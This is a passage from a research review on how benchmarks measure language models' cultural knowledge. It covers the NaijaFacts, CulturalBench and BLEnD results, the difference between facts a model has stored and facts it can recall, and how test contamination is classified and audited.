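In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the answers are official figures, such as fertility rates, and all of them are public. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions. The three strongest scored between 66% and 79%, so the other five must have averaged about 40% or less. On Nigeria, the scores ranged from 11% to 29%.

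Equal access to the web clearly did not produce equal knowledge, or much knowledge of Nigeria in any model. Afolabi and colleagues think this is because the figures are in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. The questions are less varied than one might expect from their number, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

Official statistics are far from what most people mean by culture, and the same paper's results on cultural questions are some of the best support for the web argument. Afolabi and colleagues also tested one leading model, Claude Opus 5, on all 54 African countries, and it scored 26% on statistics but 96% on 689 questions about culture. The cultural questions concerned prominent facts that people write about in prose, such as landmarks. The same model also graded the answers, and nobody checked its grading against a human's.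 Still, a score of 96% leaves very little room to separate leading models.

The result also divides Branco and colleagues' category of "encyclopedic knowledge", which includes both famous facts and statistics such as building heights. Even if leading models all know the famous facts, questions about the statistics can still tell them apart.

Older and smaller models differ even on fairly prominent facts. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), GPT-4 scored nearly 80% on questions about the United States, China and India, while Llama 3 8B and Mixtral scored above 60%. Aya and Bloomz often scored below 40% on most countries. All of these models are now old, and differences in general ability probably explain much of their ranking.

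Two models can score very differently on a cultural test built from Wikipedia even if both were almost certainly trained on it. Fung and colleagues turned Wikipedia pages into true statements about customs, had a language model invent false ones, and asked other models to tell them apart. ChatGPT accepted 91% of the true statements, while one 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 accepted only 20%. But 90% of the statements the Llama model accepted were true. It may have had a general bias against answering "true", in which case much of the gap has nothing to do with culture.

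### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer can mean that a model never learned the fact or that it failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might correctly complete a sentence about that gig in the middle of a text about Oasis, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

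The test of whether a model had stored a fact used the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The model had to either finish the sentence or answer a question, and it passed if it was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these tasks. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass four questions without the passage, two that asked for the answer directly and two that worked backwards from it.

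GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning before answering, leading models could not recall 25–33% of them. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

This refines the earlier work on frequency by separating whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. A small model such as OLMo-7B may never have learned a rare fact. In the largest models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. For facts on Wikipedia, then, it is nearly true that the best models have all learned the same material. It is much less true that they can all produce it on demand, which is what a test measures.

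Recall also depends on the question format. Models did worse on the backwards questions than on the direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a difference between models that a free-answer test would reveal. This gives some support to Branco and colleagues' preference for questions without options.

The study's facts all came from Wikipedia, however, so it provides no evidence about customs that people seldom write down. The standard for knowing a fact was also strict. A model that answered three of the four questions correctly counted as failing, although it would do well on an ordinary test.

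### What happens when a model can search the web

Web search would not improve a model's answers about a culture if the model could already recall everything the web holds about it. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether web search helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. They used about 34,000 of BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, covering ten countries, and some 2,600 questions from NormAd, which asks whether a character's behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

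Search raised the scores on both. On the BLEnD questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. One question asked for the country's most popular sports team, and the options included "coffee" and Real Madrid. Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which stands for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

The answers to many of these questions were evidently on the web, but the model had either not learned them or could not recall them. This suggests that an answer being on the web is not enough for a model to produce it. A current model would probably gain less, because it could already answer more of the questions. However, a chatbot that searches before it answers comes much closer to the equal access that Branco and colleagues assume, since any model with a good search engine can look up the same pages.

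Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also had Gemini write short stories set in each of the ten countries, with and without search. One was about people of different ages sharing a meal in Mexico. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Although search had raised the model's scores, it made no significant difference to these ratings (p = 0.83). Search also made the model more likely to endorse national stereotypes in a separate test, where the model should have said it was unsure.

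Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from cultural fluency, by which they mean writing like someone who has lived in it. The ratings are consistent with this, but they may understate what search can do, because raters marked Gemini down when it used search and sometimes summarised what a story might contain instead of telling one. In the Mexican example, the story written with search mentioned many specific dishes and games, while the one written without it was far more generic.

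## Leaked test questions and facts learned from the web

A model may answer a cultural question correctly because its training text described the culture or because it contained the test itself. Researchers call the second case contamination, and it is usually what people who distrust benchmarks have in mind. Branco and colleagues are concerned with the first. The two are easy to confuse because the answer was in the training data either way, but a dataset can have a serious problem with one and none with the other.

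### One question and four kinds of training text

Suppose a test includes the question "What do Portuguese families eat on Christmas Eve?" and the accepted answer is salt cod. Four kinds of training text could help a model answer it.

| Training text | Example | Type of contamination | Would keeping the test private prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | A copy of the dataset file | Direct | Yes |
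| A paraphrase or translation | The same question in Portuguese on a quiz site that copied the dataset | Direct | Yes |
| A page that states the fact | A recipe page about the cod that families serve on 24 December | Derivative, if the question came from it | No |
| General text about the culture | A novel set in Porto | None | No |

The types come from *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which sorts contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. It counts a paraphrase or translation of the test as direct contamination because withholding the test would have prevented that too. In derivative contamination, the training text includes the material from which someone wrote the question.

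They also describe three other types of contamination. In temporal contamination, the training text already includes the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In distributional contamination, the training data contain so many questions of one pattern that the model can answer a new one without the intended reasoning. In acquired contamination, the model gets the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

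A novel set in Porto fits none of these types. The recipe page is derivative contamination if the question writer worked from it. If the writer drew on daily life instead, as Chiu and colleagues asked their writers to do, the page merely states the same fact. *Excess Separability* (2026) also counts a question's source document as contamination, along with later discussion of the benchmark.

For all five types, Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to an answer as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without using the ability the score is supposed to measure.

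### What the score is supposed to show

If the claim is that a model knows facts about Portugal, a recipe page about cod in its training data does not invalidate the test. The model learns facts about cod from such pages, and the test measures whether it has learned them.

A ministry might instead read the same score as evidence of alignment, including what the model assumes when nobody mentions Portugal. The test question named Portuguese families, so a model could pass by recalling one sentence and still suggest turkey by default. Its score would then not come from the ability claimed, and the recipe page would count as contamination, though it didn't when the claim was only about knowledge. The web argument is therefore an objection to inferring more than knowledge from knowledge tests.

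A leaked copy of the test weakens even the narrower claim, because the test is only a sample of possible questions. A model that has memorised the cod question does, in a sense, know about cod, but its answer is no evidence that it could answer questions it hasn't memorised. Learning facts from the web causes a milder version of this problem if the test writers picked facts that the web covers unusually well, because the score then overstates what the model knows about the rest of the culture.

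Models often fail to recall rare facts, even after training on pages that state them. In *Daisy*, Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 741 questions about works in Denmark's official Culture Canon. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and a native speaker checked them. All five models were almost certainly trained on those pages, but the best scored 0.27 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers argue that the scores would be high if contamination dominated. This is reasonable, but some of the questions ask for the dimensions of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music, which few Danes could answer either.

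Nielsen and colleagues avoided Denmark's citizenship test partly because its questions and answer key circulate widely online. A model could have read that test word for word, which differs from having read about Danish history.

### How an audit finds copied questions

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training text for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index that makes 46 terabytes of web text searchable, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. The procedure has four steps:

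1. Take up to 1,000 test questions from a benchmark, without their answers. For reading tests, take the passage instead.
2. Cut each one into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word.
3. Search the collection for each string, and work out what share of the strings appear at least once.
4. Label the question "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between.

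In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages used for training, 27.7% of the questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, were dirty. The rate was 32.6% for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and zero for several newer or differently built tests. A language model then sorted the dirty cases. In 82.6% of those from DCLM-baseline, the question appeared with its correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and in another 10.9% it appeared without the answer.

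The highest rate, 40.1%, was for SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, so this figure mostly reflects the presence of the source pages and is weak evidence that anyone copied the questions. Even an exact-match audit can therefore fail to distinguish the first case from the third.

Cultural questions would make the mixing worse because they are often short. The cod question has 49 characters, so it doesn't fill a 50-character string. An auditor could search for the whole sentence, but a recipe site might use the same words as a heading without copying a test. Xu and colleagues had this problem with "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated dialogue. Exact matching also misses any copy with a changed word or even a changed capital letter.

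### Duplicates in different words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for the copies that exact matching misses. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched about 260 gigabytes of training data from Olmo 3, an open model, comprising a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to judge a selection of the closest matches for each test item.

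Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Olmo's developers had already filtered the training data. When they ran the duplicates through filters that leading developers have described, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

Training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, raised its accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy rose as much on the half the model had not seen. Training on texts that resembled the test items made almost no difference. Scores on a separate detective-story test also stayed flat, though Olmo had scored near chance on that test from the start.

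In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in four duplicates of each item for every 10,000 training examples, which they estimated to be the natural rate. The duplicates still made up 5% of the training examples, because 125 items had four each. In three different models, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. The effect also varies by task. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates either barely improved accuracy or reduced it.

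None of these tests was cultural, and the result probably applies only partly to tests that are. A model can learn a method from a reworded reasoning problem and use it on other problems in the same test, but it can't learn what Portuguese families eat at Easter from a reworded question about Christmas cod. It might still learn from many such questions the short style of answer that an automatic scorer accepts.

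The definition also works poorly for facts. If a semantic duplicate is anything that is enough to solve the test item, a recipe page that mentions the Christmas cod counts as one. A disguised copy of a programming problem is really different from ordinary learning material, but a disguised copy of a question about a one-line fact is almost no different. An embedding search of web text for semantic duplicates of cultural questions would mostly find pages about the culture.

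### Audits of multilingual and cultural datasets

Nobody appears to have published a contamination audit of BLEnD, CulturalBench or any other dataset devoted to culture. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks, including CulturalBench, but CulturalBench was not among the nine datasets they checked for leaks. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labelled 277 cultural benchmarks and a very large web collection by region and cultural topic. Their labels can show whether the collection covers a topic, but not whether it contains a particular test question.

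An exact-match audit would take little effort, since Xu and colleagues let anyone submit a dataset for checking. But developers reported any contamination testing for only three of the 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, and all three used techniques designed for English.

Existing multilingual audits mostly test the model, because the training text is secret. One method uses the order of the questions in a published file. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to random reorderings has probably been trained on the file, though the method does not measure how much leaked. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied this method to seven models and seven benchmarks and found signs of leakage in 45 of the 49 combinations.

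Uppadhyay and colleagues used two other methods on seven models. The first, STAMP, compares a model's performance on the original questions and on nine paraphrases of each. It flagged possible leakage in 45.5% of model-language pairs for MGSM, a set of translated arithmetic problems, but in only 1.0% for INCLUDE and none for MILU, two newer datasets with regional exam questions. At the threshold they used, STAMP should falsely flag about 5% of pairs without leakage, so the rates for INCLUDE and MILU are no sign of leakage.

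The second method is a quiz in which the model must pick the original question from among versions with some words replaced. Random guessing would score 20%. The average for INCLUDE was 18.8%, but Gemma 3 12B reached 40.6% and Qwen3 4B only 9.3%. The quiz is too unreliable to show whether this gap means that Gemma had seen the questions and Qwen had not. It names the dataset, and changing only that name moved one model's score by 23 points. Both methods also depend on another model to write the altered versions, which it does less well in small languages, so a low rate in Amharic may reflect poor paraphrases.

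Test questions can also leak through translation. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes an experiment that further trained two multilingual models on translated test questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that contamination in one language can inflate scores in another. A Portuguese dataset translated from a leaked English one may therefore already be compromised when it is released.

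### Cultivar: the same sentences with local content

The audit most similar to a cultural one tests translation. FLORES, a widely used set of sentences translated into about 200 languages, has been public since 2021. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026) adapted 200 of its sentences to 27 combinations of language and place. GPT-5.5 replaced the people, organisations and locations with local ones and kept the sentence structure. A person who knew both the language and the place then checked every sentence. If a model has learned the FLORES sentences themselves, its translations should get worse when these details change.

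Chen and colleagues had 32 models translate both versions into English and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Most models' average scores changed by less than 2 points, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Two models' scores dropped much more, Aya Expanse 8B's by 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B's by 9.7.

The drop affects comparisons between models. On the original sentences, Aya scored 50.5 and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 44.2. On the localised ones, both scored about 44. A buyer who relied on FLORES would have seen Aya's 6-point lead, but not that it disappeared when the names changed.

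Leakage may not be the whole explanation. Neither model reproduced words from the original translations much more often than the others did, so Chen and colleagues found no direct evidence of memorised text and describe the two as possibly overfitted to FLORES. STAMP flagged Aya Expanse 8B on FLORES in only 2 of 204 languages. The local content also differs in difficulty. Models translated Chinese sentences about the United States better than Chinese sentences about China or Singapore. That difference could not by itself explain why only two of 32 models fell so far, but it suggests that some drops may have causes other than leakage.

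### False gaps and hidden gaps

Cultivar suggests how uneven leakage could create a difference between models. Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of unleaked questions correctly, and a share *l* of the test has leaked to it. If it gets every leaked question right, its score is

score = k + l(1 − k)

Let an adapted model know 60% of the material and its base model 50%, so that the true gap is 10 points.

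| Leakage | Adapted model | Base model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Half the test, to both | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| A fifth of the test, to the adapted model only | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| A fifth of the test, to the base model only | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If the same questions leak to both models, the gap between their scores shrinks in proportion to the share of the test that leaked. When half the test leaks, the 10-point gap falls to 5 points, and detecting it takes about 1,090 questions instead of about 380, by the power formula used earlier. If the whole test leaks, both models score 100% and the gap disappears. If more questions leak to one model than to the other, the leakage can exaggerate a real gap, hide it, or create one between models with equal knowledge.

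These are worst cases, since a model can memorise a test item without using it, a distinction drawn in work by Magar and Schwartz that *Excess Separability* cites. But uneven leakage does occur. Bloomz's developers trained it on FLORES, while *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found no reported use of FLORES in training Llama 3.1. Uneven leakage can also arise by accident. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 14.6% of the questions in OpenbookQA, a science test, were dirty in a web crawl from January 2025 and 30.2% in the next one, so two developers who scraped the web weeks apart could have collected quite different numbers of the test's questions.

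A matched pair gives some protection against leaked questions, because the adapted model starts from whatever its base model has already memorised. But the text used for adaptation may also contain test questions. A bulk collection of Portuguese pages is more likely than most to include a Portuguese quiz, and only the adapted model will then have trained on it.

When a fact is so common that every model recalls it, exposure to it has much the same effect as leakage. But if exposure is uneven, for example because adaptation taught one model more facts about Portugal, that model's higher score on a knowledge test is valid. The score may still be a poor guide to what the model assumes by default.

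### Private and refreshed tests

Withholding a dataset prevents direct contamination as long as nobody leaks it. Branco and colleagues restrict the release of Tuguesice-PT, and BertaQA, the Basque dataset, was checked for copies online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that secrecy makes results hard for outsiders to verify, and that questions may still reach training data indirectly. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet also sends its developer the questions. But the main limit for cultural tests is that withholding the cod question does not keep facts about cod out of the training data. Angulo and colleagues make the same point more generally when they note that a private test set prevents only the first of their five types.

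Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing tests in an encoded form that a model can answer but not learn from. The test's developer would publish the internal numbers that a model computes after reading a question, without the question's text. They have not yet shown that this works across different models. If it did, it would keep the question from leaking, but models could still learn the answer from a web page, such as a recipe.

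A compromise is to publish part of a dataset and keep the rest private. If the split is random, a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a similar comparison for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which the accuracy of some model families was up to 13% lower on a private set of similar problems. This would be a good check for leaked questions in a cultural dataset, but it cannot detect whether a model learned the facts from the web, because the web covers the facts in both parts equally well and both scores rise together.

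Refreshing the test with new questions at intervals makes scores from different years harder to compare. A new question about an old custom also changes only the wording, because the web has long contained descriptions of customs such as Portuguese Christmas dinners. Nielsen and colleagues suggest using cultural material from after a model's training cutoff, which would avoid earlier exposure only until the next model came out. Such a test could also cover only recent songs, films and events, which are close to the passing news that Branco and colleagues do not want in a cultural test.

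## Scores published for cultural datasets

Branco and colleagues support the claim that cultural datasets do little to tell models apart with scores that other teams have published. One example is *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), an Arabic dataset that contains human-written questions and answers about all 22 Arab countries, on 20 subjects such as celebrations, geography and history. Branco and colleagues note that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored well over 60% on a sample of these without being trained for the task. They cite similar figures for six more datasets.

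| Dataset | Content | Scores as the survey reports them |
|---|---|---|
| SaudiCulture | 441 questions on food, clothing, crafts and the like | GPT-4 well over 50% in every subset but one |
| CaLMQA | Over 50,000 questions in 23 languages | Close to or over 50% |
| Palm | 17,411 entries, 1,916 of them used for testing | Best model well over 60% |
| CultureSynth-7 | Machine-written questions in 7 languages | Best of 14 models over 75%, the others close behind |
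| DRISHTIKON | Questions with images on India, in 15 languages | Powerful models 70–80% |
| CultureScope | Questions in Chinese and Spanish, in 140 categories | Most of 11 models 70–90% |
| PerCul | Questions on Persian culture | Best model 11.3 points below ordinary people |

### What a top score can show

For most of these datasets, the survey gives only the top score, which shows how close the best model came to the maximum but not how far apart the models are. The second-best model on Palm, for example, might be 2 points behind the best or 25.

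The survey also has no fixed standard for a high score, since it treats 50%, 60% and 75% all as signs of weakness. Questions are most informative about models that get them right about half the time, so a best score of 50% or 60% is close to ideal for comparing strong models, unless it comes from a mix of questions that they all get right and questions that they all get wrong.

The criticism fits CultureSynth-7 best, because the survey also reports that the other models are close behind. It fits CultureScope less well. Branco and colleagues call that dataset almost exhausted, but by the power formula used earlier, about 60 questions would be enough to tell a model that scores 70% from one that scores 90%. Neither dataset's scores show whether the models differ in cultural knowledge or only in general ability.

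Even questions based on Wikipedia can separate models, and the models' ranking can change with the subject. *Do You Know About My Nation?* took its facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Among the older models tested, GPT-4 scored 90% on the locations of monuments, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, but only 55% on the birth years of leaders, compared with Llama's 61%.

The source of one more entry in the survey is unclear. Branco and colleagues describe a set of 30 questions on Persian holidays, food, geography and religion, on which a model with 13 billion parameters scored well over 70%. They credit the set to Mousi and colleagues (2024) in one version of their paper, and to Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), the makers of PerCul, in the workshop proceedings version. Both versions quote a guideline for writing questions about "a specific country" in the respective language or dialect,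 which seems to fit one part of a collection on several countries better than it fits PerCul. The first attribution therefore seems more likely, and if it is correct, the questions may not be Persian. Either way, the score is weak evidence, because 70% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points.

### CulturalBench

The survey is less critical of CulturalBench than of the other datasets. Chiu and colleagues built it from 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on 17 topics including food and greetings. One question asks what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues.

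The dataset has an easy and a hard version of the same questions. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it sees the options one at a time, judges each true or false, and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. Chiu and colleagues report model scores from 28.7% to 61.5% on the hard version, compared with 92.4% for people. However, one model, Mixtral 8x7B, scores well below 28.7% in their full results.

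| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| Aya 8B | 64.8% | 28.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.9% | 21.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2% | 54.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |

On the easy version, the best model came within three points of people, so the test was close to its ceiling from the start. Part of this score did not require much knowledge of the culture. Chiu and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the question and picks the option whose embedding is most similar to that of the country's name. It scored 40.4%, well above chance.

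Models score well below humans on the hard version, although it adds no new facts. Part of the drop comes from requiring four correct judgments per question. A model that is right on 88.5% of single judgments will get all four right only 61% of the time if its errors are independent, so o1's score of 61% doesn't mean that it is ignorant of two-fifths of the customs in the test. Under the same assumption, Aya's 28.7% corresponds to about 73% accuracy on single judgments.

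The change of format also reorders the models. The two Mixtral models are level on the easy version but more than 23 points apart on the hard one, and DeepSeek V3 falls from just above Llama 3.1 70B to 16 points below it. Since the models can hardly have lost knowledge between the two versions, a likelier cause is that some of them tend to call any plausible statement true. This does little harm when a model has to choose the best of four options, but it greatly lowers a score that requires four correct judgments. Scores are more spread out on the hard version, but some of that spread probably reflects this answering habit rather than knowledge of Singapore.

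### Choosing questions that models fail

Chiu and colleagues used language models to help write difficult questions. They first asked annotators what makes their culture different from mainstream US culture. An AI helper turned each annotator's description of a custom into a four-option question. The annotator could then try the question on a second model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the pilot), see which option it chose and how confidently, and reword the question to make it harder.

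The platform suggested ways to do this, such as adding a "not", making the question more specific, or including a wrong option that would be right in the United States. For a question about the age at which German children start drinking alcohol, one suggested wrong option was 21, and the right answer was 14. Five people from the country or region then checked each question, and Chiu and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This left 1,696 of the more than 3,600 questions.

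Rewording the questions made them harder for the models, as intended. In the pilot, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 61% on first drafts to 50% after ten revisions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 49% to 37.5%. But adding a "not" to a question doesn't change the custom it tests, so at least some of this drop reflects how well a model handles awkward wording.

More generally, a writer who keeps the questions that a model fails will collect failures of every kind. The model may never have learned the custom, it may have misread a negation, or the answer key may be doubtful. The human score of 92.4% is fairly good evidence that the answer keys are sound, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the cultural knowledge or misread the question. Low scores at release therefore show that the test is hard, but they would be just as low if the difficulty lay entirely in the wording. Evidence that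 the difficulty is cultural would have to come from elsewhere, such as a comparison of models known to differ.

This method also affects the argument about web training data. Dropping the questions that a model already answers correctly is a sensible way to avoid a ceiling, because it removes customs that every model knows, but the resulting scores soon go out of date. The published results cover models from early 2025 and before, and the question writers designed their traps for a model that was already old by then.

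Although annotators wrote about their own countries, the opening instruction is also open to the complaint about the outsider's view, because it steered them towards whatever would surprise an American. A Portuguese writer following it might leave out a custom that Portugal shares with the United States, even if that custom is important to the Portuguese.

### Questions with several right answers

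Branco and colleagues concede that CulturalBench is challenging, but object that models struggle with questions that have more than one correct answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. They see this as another example of the weakness of generalisations. Chiu and colleagues instead fault the models for choosing the stereotypical answer, chopsticks, and rejecting the spoon. On average, the models scored 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with more than one.

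Both readings have some merit. An option counts as correct if at least four of the five checkers chose it. If only three chose the spoon, a model that accepts it gets the whole question wrong, even though it has the facts about Chinese table settings right. The model has to predict what five particular people count as "usually", which is the wrong kind of difficulty for a test of cultural knowledge. However, people's scores dropped by only 6.1 points on these questions. Locals evidently apply the word in much the same way, so a model that cannot do so may lack some real cultural knowledge.

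Only 142 of the 1,696 questions have several right answers, so the dispute matters less than its prominence in the survey suggests. Without those questions, o1's score on the hard version would rise from 61.4% to about 65%.

Regional differences are larger. The models averaged 57.9% on North America, 41.5% on South America and 37.8% on the Middle East. These figures are rough because North America has only 54 questions, but their order matches the amount of web text about each region.

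### BLEnD in 2024 and 2026

Scores on BLEnD's short-answer questions varied even more between countries. In 2024, Myung and colleagues asked 16 models these questions in the local languages. The average score was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. Language explains part of this, since for small languages the models did better when asked in English. It cannot explain all of it, because GPT-4 scored about 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although it answered in Korean for both.

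These results don't fit easily with a simple version of the web argument. Models found the same 500 templates nearly impossible for Ethiopia and fairly easy for the United States, so a dataset can be at its ceiling for one country and far below it for another.

A contest in 2026 provides newer results. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of language and culture, and 62 teams submitted final entries. The organisers also tested two models with simple prompts, one of them GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Its scores on some of the new countries show how much depends on the format:

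| Country or region | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Bulgaria | 60.2% | 57.0% | 99.2% |
| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

Scores on the multiple-choice version are close to the maximum. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on the new countries, and the winning team, which had several copies of a model debate the doubtful answers, reached 94.8%. The wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model can often choose correctly by recognising which answers are foreign.

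The GPT-4.1 baseline averaged 59.5% on the short answers. The best team got the same average with a newer model, GPT-5.2, that could look things up in a store of documents. Short answers separate models better than multiple choice does. GPT-4.1 led the other baseline, a Qwen model, by 7.5 points on short answers and 3.1 on multiple choice.

Some of that larger lead comes from language. GPT-4.1 was 17 points ahead of Qwen on short answers in Irish, but only 8 points ahead when both answered the questions about Ireland in English. A buyer who saw only the Irish scores might overestimate how much less Qwen knows about Ireland.

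Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the 40 missing points either. The exact-match scorer rejects some good answers, and when one team asked people to grade its system's Persian answers, they rated it 18 points higher than the scorer did. The short-answer scores for the United States also suggest a practical limit well below 100%, which models may already have reached in 2024. The 16 models from that year averaged 79%, and GPT-4.1 scored 80.2%. A model may know American daily life well and still lose a fifth of the points because five respondents happened not to mention its answer.

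The gaps for other countries have narrowed but remain. Among the original countries, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% on northern Nigeria in Hausa. Even with multiple choice, it scored only 77% on Ethiopia, compared with 97% on the United Kingdom.

Another problem with the original 2024 questions is that a very high score may mean the system had access to the published answers. The team that won the short-answer track averaged 59.5% on the new countries but scored between 93% and 100% on every original one, including 97.8% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini had trained them on the 2024 release. The team's document store could also have contained the answers. Either explanation is more believable than real knowledge, because a native speaker would not match a list of other people's answers every time.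 The organisers therefore ranked the teams on the new countries only.

Strong models score higher when answers are marked by meaning instead of by exact match. *TARAZ* (2026) marked the Persian part of BLEnD this way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 76% in every category and almost 90% on holidays and leisure. Gemma 2 27B, the best open model in the comparison, scored 46% on food and 51% on family life. The best commercial models were thus approaching the maximum score on the Persian questions, but the questions still separated them from smaller models.

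### Newer tests of current models

Models still score well below the maximum on several tests from 2026. *MSQA* (2026) contains short factual questions sourced in each language rather than translated from English. It reports F-scores out of 100 for 21 models. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.8. Questions about beliefs and values were generally easier than those about history, symbols and social norms.

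Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.3 in Portuguese and 68.9 in French, but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. *MSQA* attributes such unevenness to how much text about each culture a model's training data probably contained. That does not explain these results well, because the slightly older Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and a new version is unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's knowledge of Thailand. Opus 4.7 may decline to answer more often, or phrase its answers in a way that the grader rejects. If so, the 34-point gap between the two models in Thai has little to do with their knowledge of Thai culture.

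Images are another way to make a test harder. *PUMA* (2026) tests models on pictures and documents from Poland. On pictures of Polish history and culture, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20%, Claude Opus 4.7 62% and Claude Fable 5 76%. On contemporary life, Opus 4.7 scored only 36% and Fable 5 62%. This fits the claim that the web covers high culture well. It also shows that questions about present-day life can still be hard for a leading model, at least when they come with a picture.

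*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, July 2026) reports the widest differences between leading models. The team wrote 103 prompts in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, about half on culture and half on language. Native speakers graded the responses, awarding points for each thing a good answer had to contain and subtracting points for errors, so a score could fall below zero.

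| Model | Egyptian culture | Iraqi culture | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 16.7% | 62.3% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 64.1% | −23.2% | 38.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.3% | −9.4% | 6.4% |

One prompt asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The everyday names come from the notes' colours, red and green. Muse Spark gave slang terms for other sums of money, attributed the names to inflation after 2003, and scored −70%. Any Iraqi shopper would know the answer, but people have more reason to say these words than to write them, so they may be rare on the web.

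The prompt writers tried each prompt on a model first and revised or dropped those it answered perfectly, so the scores understate how well these models handle ordinary questions about Egypt or Iraq. A single person graded each answer. Abdoli and colleagues also found that the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so the grading may explain part of the gap between the two countries' scores. Comparisons between models on the same country's prompts are more reliable, and on Egyptian culture Gemini and Muse Spark score more than 40 points higher than Grok. Grok's lead over Muse Spark on Iraqi culture could easily be chance, because that set has only 15 prompts.

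### Cultural and general rankings

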